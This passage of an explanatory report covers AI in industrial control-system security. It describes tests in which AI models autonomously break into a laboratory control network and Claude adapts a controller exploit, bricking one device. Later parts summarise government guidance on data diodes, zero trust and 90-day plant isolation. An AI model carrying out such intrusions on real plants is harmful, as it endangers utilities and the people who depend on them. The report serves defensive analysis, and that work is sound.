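Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or raised alerts, but the models often found another route. Some equipment was harder to control. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's ordinary commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. Booz Allen claims they did in one run what would previously have taken several specialists days.

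The laboratory was isolated from the outside world, but its machines were connected to one another, so the tests measured how well the models could get through segmentation. They provide little evidence about a true air gap, because a model running outside the plant cannot scan a network it has no connection to. An attacker could still use the model to study manuals or prepare files for somebody to carry in, as Stuxnet's developers had to do.

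Moving an arm is also much easier than causing a specific kind of damage. At the water tower, an intruder might start the pump with one command, but the controller would stop it when the water reached 7 metres. To overfill the tower, the intruder would have to know about that rule and any separate overflow alarm, and get around both. Some of that information might not be on the network.

Attackers need less knowledge to cause cruder damage, and losing water pressure harms a town about as much whether or not they planned that exact result. Pogorelec notes that over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers changed passwords and temporarily prevented some operators from monitoring their systems.

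Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security services for industrial systems, as advertised in its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*. It published a separate report on AI attackers alongside a new AI security product, and said that its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 per cent, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. The company also chose the eight objectives and built the network, so the score of eight out of eight partly reflects how hard it made the test.

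A government test gives some independent support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no security products to sell, built a practice network called Zero Energy with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so an ordinary customer might not get the same result. But the test is good evidence that the strongest models can find routes the network's designers did not know about.

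### One flaw in two controllers

In the Booz Allen tests, the models mostly used the equipment's intended functions. An experiment that Forescout published in September 2026 shows how much harder it is to take over a controller through a flaw in its built-in software.

The researchers began with an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a device. It worked on one WAGO controller, and they wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Both controllers depended on the same flawed networking software from another supplier, but the exploit relied on details that differed between them.

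Claude had the original exploit, a copy of the second controller's built-in software, and the controller itself. It also had analysis tools and a researcher to help.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first found a different possible flaw. In later sessions it produced an exploit that did not work, then one that crashed the controller. Taking control of the device was much harder, and Claude spent a long time on wrong explanations and irrelevant code. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could work with more material at once. They pointed it to the relevant part of the software and helped the model interpret it.

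Eventually Claude worked out that the controller was erasing the attack code before it could run, and found a way around it. Within 12 minutes it had two working versions, each of which made the controller send a harmless message over the network. This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and the computing cost $535.74 at the supplier's prices.

The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a program that would let them keep controlling the device remotely. One attempt overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory, and the controller never worked again.

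Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working. So the experiment does not show that an unskilled attacker could do this. An exploit that sends a message also achieves much less than one that runs a pump at the wrong speed without the operator noticing. The destroyed controller shows that an attacker can cause physical disruption by mistake, perhaps before achieving anything intended.

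AI may already be able to do more than this result shows, because Forescout used neither Mythos nor GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it names as examples of frontier models. Once somebody has solved the hard part of an attack on one controller, adapting it to others with the same flaw could become cheaper, which matters for plants that have only that flaw in common. Forescout sells products that monitor such devices, so it benefits if operators worry about this trend. But it also published the failures and the cost, which make the present danger look smaller.

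### What obscurity is worth now

Security through obscurity means that a system's main protection is that outsiders do not know how it works or that it exists. Industrial equipment has had much of this protection. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security gives the example of a system with only 12 copies in the world. Few attackers would have spent weeks learning about it, because they could rarely reuse that knowledge.

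Wieczorek says that such an effort now takes an attacker "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". That may be about right for looking up an unfamiliar product, but the WAGO exploit took more than 170 times as much money and time, not counting the researcher's work. LLMs have therefore weakened the protection a device gets from being unfamiliar much faster than the protection it gets from being hard to break into.

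Suppose intruders break into the offices of 100 utilities in a year, and 2 of them notice a link to the control network and try to use it. If one attempt in ten succeeds, there is one successful intrusion every five years. If AI helps 20 of the intruders notice the link and try it, the rate rises to two a year, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A stronger login that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would bring the rate back to one every five years.

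These numbers are invented, but they show why the Monterrey attempt matters even though the password stopped it. An operator who relied on nobody noticing the gateway would have lost that protection within hours.

Attackers may also need less time once they are inside. At the Polish heating plant, staff had about a week to notice the intruders before any controllers stopped. The Booz Allen network was too different for a direct comparison, but operators should not count on having a week in future.

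Attackers already use AI in some attacks on control equipment. In August, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* on an advisory about this from the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies. But Doc McConnell, a former CISA official at the security company Finite State, told Alspach that many attacks on OT need nothing new. McConnell expects AI mainly to increase the number and speed of ordinary attacks, which exploit exposed equipment and weak passwords.

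### Operators can look first

The utility in Monterrey could have used an AI model to run the same survey on its own network and found the gateway before the attacker did. Government guidance advises operators to map their connections. A model could compare firewall rules, old drawings and recorded network traffic, then list every link that appears in the traffic but not in the drawings.

Operators have some advantages here. They can log in to their own equipment, ask the engineer who installed it and spend a month on the work. Once they find a link, they can remove it or limit what it can carry. In the Booz Allen laboratory, for example, an operator could have asked whether one gateway needed to be logged in to 14 devices all the time.

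AI may also make it affordable to protect rare equipment. Wieczorek argues that security companies could not justify developing a product for 12 systems, but that AI agents can now tailor protection to them. *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, by the industrial security company Insane Cyber, describes an investigation at a real industrial site. The company itself estimates that the investigation would have taken one of its best analysts about 120 hours. A frontier model produced a first version in ten minutes, though somebody would still have to check its findings.

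An AI tool's answers need checking because a wrong one can lead to a wrong action on working equipment. Forescout considers a mistake by an authorised AI agent a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack a controller. Even a survey can do harm if it sends unexpected messages to old devices. Havex's search for industrial servers, for example, crashed some of the servers' programs. A model that works from recorded traffic and copies of settings avoids this problem, but it will miss any link that carried no traffic during the recording.

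Forescout warns that defenders who need a person to approve every action may fall behind automated attackers. It advises operators to decide in advance which responses software may carry out and how to reverse them. Blocking an office computer for ten minutes is easy to undo, but it may not be easy to undo the effects of cutting off a controller that can stop safely only when it can reach the control room.

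A map also has to reach the people who need it. At the Hatch nuclear plant, technicians already knew about the two-way link, but the engineer who installed the update did not know what it would do. A survey of network traffic would also miss many of the links that have caused trouble elsewhere. It would not show the contractors' laptops at Natanz, or that two neighbouring utilities buy the same weather forecast. To find such links, somebody has to ask contractors and purchasing staff what comes into the plant and who supplies it.

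## Government guidance: connecting AI with care and being ready to disconnect

Once operators have found a plant's links, they have to decide which to keep and how to run the plant without the rest. Government agencies published three documents on these decisions between December 2025 and July 2026. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers connecting AI to a plant. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) covers who and what should get access to a control system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* advice on isolating vital systems covers how to cut a plant off from other networks and keep it running.

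| Document | Date | Issued by | Written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | 3 December 2025 | CISA, the NSA and the FBI in the United States; the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Zero-trust paper | 29 April 2026 | CISA, the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State | Mainly US government bodies that run OT |
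| Isolation advice | 28 July 2026 | The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Operators of critical infrastructure |

None of the three documents creates a legal duty. Operators follow the AI principles voluntarily, and the zero-trust paper consists of recommendations. The isolation advice often uses the word "must", but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that they use it to mean best practice, and they tell operators to check their own country's law.

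### A model that predicts generator failures

In the AI principles, CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that wants a model to predict an industrial generator's failures 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could cost much more than an early replacement, especially if the company relies on the warnings.

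Like most predictive models, this one works at the plant's operational levels, below the office networks. It can read the data but not change anything in the plant. Maintenance staff receive its recommendations and decide what to do.

That decision takes some work because real failures are rare. Suppose the company has ten generators and each fails about once in five years, so about two fail each year. If the model checks every generator daily and raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, staff will get about 36 false alarms a year. Even if the model predicts both real failures, only about 1 alarm in 19 will be genuine.

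A technician should therefore check a generator before taking it apart. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to test the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. They advise operators to put the AI's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, but are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices it.

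The guidance is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A language model can invent a plausible answer, and an operator might act on it. At the generator plant, a language model could reasonably draft a work order or find a page in a manual, but it should not decide whether a generator with an overheating bearing is safe to run.

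The agencies also say AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. This supports the concern in the survey by Thapa and colleagues, but the agencies give no example or estimate.

Every AI-enabled process should have a fallback to ordinary automation or manual work, as Google's cooling system did. For the generators, the fallback could be an inspection every three months, whether or not the model has raised an alarm. It would be much weaker if the company had stopped those inspections to achieve its 15 per cent saving.

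### Sending data out

If a server outside the plant fetches data from the historian, it needs a login and an open route into the control network. An intruder who took over the server would have both. CISA and its partners therefore prefer a push-based design, in which the plant sends out copies of its data and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. They also recommend sending data to business networks one way, through a storage area where staff can audit it.

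The fictional company limits the export to 80 per cent of the network's capacity. Vibration data could quickly reach that limit on old equipment. Suppose each of the ten generators has four sensors, and each sensor takes 10,000 two-byte readings a second. Together they produce 6.4 million bits a second, or 64 per cent of an old 10-megabit connection. Three more generators would push the total above 80 per cent. The plant could avoid this by sending summaries, such as the strength of the vibration at several frequencies once a minute.

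A data diode can ensure that data only flows out of the plant, but engineers need to install it carefully. Many programs wait for the receiver to acknowledge a message. A diode blocks the acknowledgement, so the sender may stop or keep resending the message. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations in this way. Engineers can solve the problem with a program on the plant's side that sends the missing acknowledgements.

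Even a perfect diode cannot protect data once it has left the plant. A temperature reading normally loses its value quickly, but a model trained on it may retain some of the information for years. A supplier that collects readings from many plants is also a more useful target for attackers, who could use the data to plan a more precise attack.

### Getting a retrained model back in

A model can become less accurate when the plant changes, such as when a generator vibrates differently after a repair. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining their models with new plant data. If the supplier does this outside the plant and the model runs inside, somebody has to bring the new weights in by another route, because the diode that carries the readings out only works in one direction.

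| Design | What has to come in | If the outside links fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs and trains outside | Its advice | No new advice |
| Model runs inside, trains outside | New weights and software fixes | It continues with its old weights |
| Model runs and trains inside | Software fixes | It can continue and learn from new data |

The agencies advise against persistent inbound access, but this advice still allows occasional deliveries. Staff could test new model weights on a separate machine and carry them in once a month. The plant could instead install a second diode pointing inward, so that staff wouldn't have to carry the weights in. But two diodes pointing in opposite directions create a two-way path, so the plant would have to check strictly what the inward one delivers. Byres's argument that files have to enter an isolated plant somehow applies to model weights too.

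Running the model outside the control network avoids importing weights into it, and maintenance staff can read the model's advice on an office screen. CISA and its partners would ideally have operators monitor the AI on their existing control-room screens, but that would require sending data into the control network. A separate control-room screen connected only to the outside network would avoid this.

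Training inside the plant makes it much easier to keep the plant isolated, but the model would have very few failures to learn from. The ten generators would fail about ten times in five years, while a supplier with data from 1,000 similar generators would see about 200 failures a year. The additional data is a good reason to train outside the plant, although the supplier's mistakes would then affect every customer.

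The AI principles include several questions that operators should settle with a supplier before buying:

- Can the product work on site, without constant access to the internet or the supplier's cloud?
- What software does it contain, and where does the supplier host the model?
- Will the supplier train its models on the plant's data?
- Can the operator switch the AI features off?
- Will the supplier warn customers if it finds that the AI can give bad advice?

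Even ordinary equipment may not be able to work on site without an outside connection, since some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet. Operators should also ask how long the software will run if it cannot contact the supplier to check its licence.

### Zero trust on equipment that trusts everyone

On a traditional network, a computer that gets past the firewall can often reach many others. Zero trust removes that automatic access. Because an intruder may already be inside, the network keeps checking who wants access, to what, and in what circumstances.

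Suppose the supplier's engineer needs to adjust the generator model. With an ordinary VPN password, the engineer's laptop might also be able to reach the generators' controllers. Under zero trust, the engineer would use a password and a second proof of identity to log in to a jump host, a protected computer in the buffer zone between office and plant. The jump host would record the session and let the engineer reach only the model's server, for perhaps two hours.

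The controllers may be decades old and unable to verify commands. Most OT networks have no authentication or encryption, according to CISA and its partners, so a controller may carry out commands from any computer that can send them. Old devices may also lack the computing power for security software, or installing it may void their warranty. Even a routine security scan can take one offline. The agencies conclude that applying office-style zero trust everywhere in OT would be unreasonable.

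Operators can put security checks in front of old equipment that cannot perform them itself. A gateway can encrypt a controller's messages before they cross an untrusted network, and the jump host can require a second proof of identity. These checks do not protect the controller from an intruder who gets past the gateway. Monitoring can help detect such an intruder, because a control network changes little from day to day and an unusual command stands out more than it would on an office network.

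Security checks can also lock out an operator who needs to stop a generator quickly, which could be dangerous. CISA and its partners call for emergency accounts with short lifetimes and strict auditing. They also consider signing messages generally safer than encrypting them in full, because an expired certificate doesn't have to stop operations if the equipment can still read the messages.

They advise operators to keep the plant's login system separate from the office's, so that someone who steals an office password cannot use it to log in to the plant's systems. This separation also makes isolation easier, because plant staff can still log in when the office network is unavailable.

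### Where to cut, and what else stops

An isolation point is a place where staff can disconnect vital systems from everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners distinguish isolation from physical separation, in which systems share no active equipment. If the plant and the office share a network switch, unplugging the office may not isolate the plant, and turning the switch off would stop both.

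The agencies recommend disconnecting in stages as a threat grows, and illustrate this with a fictional electricity transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from computers on the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between the control systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to other companies' control systems.
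5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

At the generator plant, the supplier's engineer would lose access to the model at stage 1. The data export would stop at stage 3, unless the plant kept a diode running. The agencies say that, with expert advice, diodes may keep some data flowing during a long isolation. The supplier could then continue analysing the readings and telephone its warnings to the plant.

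Supporting services that cross the isolation point are harder to find. The examples in the isolation advice include shared logins, storage, backups, virtual machines, certificates, clock signals, and the address service (DNS) that lets computers find each other by name. An office server often provides these services, and plant staff may not think about them as long as they are working. The list does not mention AI, so an operator would have to add the model's hosting, licence and retraining.

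The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a partial test can miss a dependency. Suppose the generators' control system gets the time from head office and uses a nearby substation as a backup, but the substation also gets its time from head office. If staff disconnect only the generators from head office, the substation supplies the correct time and the test succeeds. If they disconnect both, neither has a reliable time source.

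A short test, such as a one-day exercise, can also miss delayed failures, such as a licence that expires after 30 days. Engineers can look for these problems by copying the software onto a test machine and setting its clock forward by 90 days.

### Ninety days without outside links

The 90-day target comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's October 2025 *CI Fortify* guidance, which encouraged operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The July 2026 advice specifies only an "extended period". A similar US initiative aims for weeks to months, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that, under this initiative, operators should prepare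 to manage without reliable telecommunications, internet access or suppliers.

If the generator company cuts every outside link for 90 days, including its diode, the generators keep running because their controllers work locally. The effect on the AI and its supporting services depends on how the company set them up.

| Service | Assumption that causes trouble | When trouble starts |
|---|---|---|
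| Predictions | The model runs in the supplier's cloud | Immediately |
| Retraining | The supplier retrains the model every month | At the first missed delivery |
| Licence | The software must contact the supplier every 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Logins | Only the office server can check passwords | Immediately for many new logins |
| Computer names | Only the office has the list of addresses | As soon as saved addresses expire |
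| Certificates | The office issues the renewals | When the next certificate expires |
| Clocks | The plant has no time source of its own | Gradually |
| Security updates | They arrive through an online server | At the first missed update |

If the model is in the cloud, staff still have the warnings it gave before the cut, which should cover roughly the next 30 days. That leaves 60 days without warnings. With two failures a year, the company should expect 0.33 failures in that time (2 × 60/365), which gives about a 28 per cent chance of at least one. Regular inspections might catch a failure, so losing the model matters most if the company has cut back on inspections or spare parts.

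A model inside the plant could keep working for all 90 days, but only if its licence allows it. Missing three monthly updates would probably do little harm if the generators did not change. The missed updates could matter more if staff rebuilt a generator during the isolation, because the model might flag its new vibration as a fault.

Certificates are easy to overlook. Suppose the system relies on five, each valid for a year, with expiry dates spread randomly through the year. The chance that at least one expires during the 90 days is 1 − (275/365)⁵, or about 76 per cent. The company could renew them all before cutting the links, but only if it had some warning.

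Clock problems take longer to appear. An ordinary computer clock might gain or lose 1.7 seconds a day (20 parts per million), or about two and a half minutes over 90 days. If one clock runs fast and another slow by that much, they will differ by five minutes on day 87. By default, Windows login systems can reject a computer whose clock is more than five minutes out. Computers that take their time from the same local server would drift together, which would avoid the problem.

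Smaller clock errors could still cause the model to make mistakes. If the vibration sensor's clock is two minutes ahead of the power meter's, the data will show a generator shaking for two minutes after it has stopped, and the model might report a fault. A satellite receiver would provide the right time, but it depends on a signal from outside. A good atomic clock on site would stay accurate to well under a second without an outside signal.

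The company can prevent most of these failures by buying an offline licence and running its own login, address, certificate and time servers. It would then have to maintain more equipment and probably keep more backups. CISA and its partners also recommend keeping licensed engineering software on site, since staff may need it to restore a controller. The company should also keep a copy of the AI's current weights there, with everything needed to install them.

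The Australian guidance warns that staff will probably have to carry out by hand the processes that normally cross the boundary automatically. If the plant normally exchanges output figures with the grid operator every half hour, staff would have to pass on 4,320 sets of figures in 90 days. The plant would also compete with others for suppliers, fuel and specialists during a crisis.

Isolation also does not stop malware that is already inside. Stuxnet, for example, could attack without outside instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild vital systems from offline backups. Reconnecting after 90 days would also be risky, because the plant's software would have missed three months of security fixes.

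### How long operators can run by hand

An isolated plant's controllers and control-room screens may still work, so staff may not have to run it by hand. Manual operation is the fallback if those fail too. Most surveys ask about manual operation, which is harder, so they may underestimate how many plants could run in isolation.

*Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports that 61 per cent of water facilities in a 2024 survey had tested and confirmed that they could run manually. The other 39 per cent could not or were unsure. A 2023 survey by the SANS Institute, covering more industries, found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it.

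These figures are moderately encouraging, but they do not show how long the operators could continue. The only figure for duration is much lower. In the SANS survey that Zorz reported, 15 per cent of practitioners said they could run critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours, and ninety days is 45 times as long as that.

"Manual" operation can also mean either using a local panel or opening valves by hand. In *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity Survey*, Hildick-Smith, Bulbul and Celona asked public water systems about manual operation in December 2021. They wondered how many of the systems that could run manually would do so from a local panel that relies on a networked controller. An attack on the controller could disable that panel too. Staff can avoid this problem by opening valves by hand, but they can look after far fewer valves that way.

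The Massachusetts survey also asked how often staff practised. Of the 61 systems that gave an answer, 26 practised at least every three months, 15 practised once a year, and 20 chose "other". Even these figures are probably too optimistic for the state as a whole, because only 105 of about 1,600 systems replied, and Hildick-Smith and colleagues thought those that did were probably the ones most interested in security.

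Practicing manual operation matters because automation changes what staff know. FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), training material for Florida water utilities, warns that longtime SCADA users may not know what manual operation involves. It recommends starting with discussions and small drills, and inviting "old-timers" to demonstrate. It also suggests recording flow rates, pump settings and valve positions while the plant is running well, so operators can copy them. CISA and its partners worry that AI could erode manual skills further.

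Ninety days of manual work also requires enough people. If it adds one post that must be staffed day and night, someone has to cover 168 hours a week. At 40 hours each, the plant needs more than four extra people, before allowing for holidays or illness. A plant that got through a two-day drill by asking everyone to work longer might not be able to continue for a second week.

A long disruption is quite possible. In the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, almost 20 per cent of facilities needed more than a month to recover fully from an incident. A target of several weeks therefore seems reasonable, although these facilities did not necessarily run by hand or in isolation for a month. The evidence for choosing three months is weaker.

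### Strict isolation or a monitored connection

The best argument for strict isolation is that an attacker on the internet cannot use a connection that does not exist. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call physical isolation the most effective form of protection. AI strengthens this argument if it helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster. The agency's announcement of the advice, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, lists advanced AI among the developments making attackers more capable.

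In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, the consultant Patrick Miller argues that operators of many control systems cannot install a fix within three days, but they can decide whether to expose those systems to the internet. His argument supports removing unnecessary connections. It is less convincing as a reason to remove every connection, because a plant can have a supervised link without being reachable from the whole internet.

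Isolating a plant also creates security problems. Its software falls behind on fixes, and specialists elsewhere cannot see what is happening inside. Staff have to use more memory sticks, and the machine that checks those sticks for malware may also be missing updates. CISA and its partners warn that suddenly cutting off a connected plant could disrupt a process and cause a safety incident, so security staff should first agree with operators what can continue and for how long.

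A monitored connection lets the supplier correct a faulty model quickly and one security team watch many sites. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, recommends supporting AI-enabled defences in OT as well as better resilience during disruptions. These aims can conflict when a defence depends on an outside connection. CISA and its partners note that most products that detect attacks on individual computers rely on the supplier's servers, which an isolated plant cannot reach. They recommend a staging server in the buffer zone to download updates and pass them on, but the plant would still stop getting new updates when it cut its links.

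Monitoring also costs money every day, even without an attack. Staff have to read the alerts and maintain the jump hosts and firewalls, which need fixes more often than the equipment behind them. If nobody reads the alerts at night, the plant still has the risks of a connection but loses much of the protection that monitoring provides.

WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), written for the US water industry, says that many utilities cannot physically isolate every site. Suppose a utility cut the links to 50 remote pumping stations and sent someone to each one daily. At an hour per visit, including travel, this would take 50 hours of work a day, or at least seven people working eight-hour shifts every day for three months.

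Such a utility could use dedicated optical fibres to keep its own sites connected while isolating them from everything else. If it has to use a telephone company's network, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend using strong encryption on separate devices and treating the network as potentially hostile. Encryption cannot keep the link working, so each station also needs to be able to run safely without it.

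The fictional generator company would gain little from a permanent inbound connection. Its model gives 30 days' warning, so a daily export and a monthly delivery of new weights would probably be enough, even though the company asks for near-real-time processing. A cloud service that adjusts cooling equipment every five minutes would lose most of its value without a permanent inbound connection, so its operator has a stronger reason to accept one and to practise running the equipment without it.
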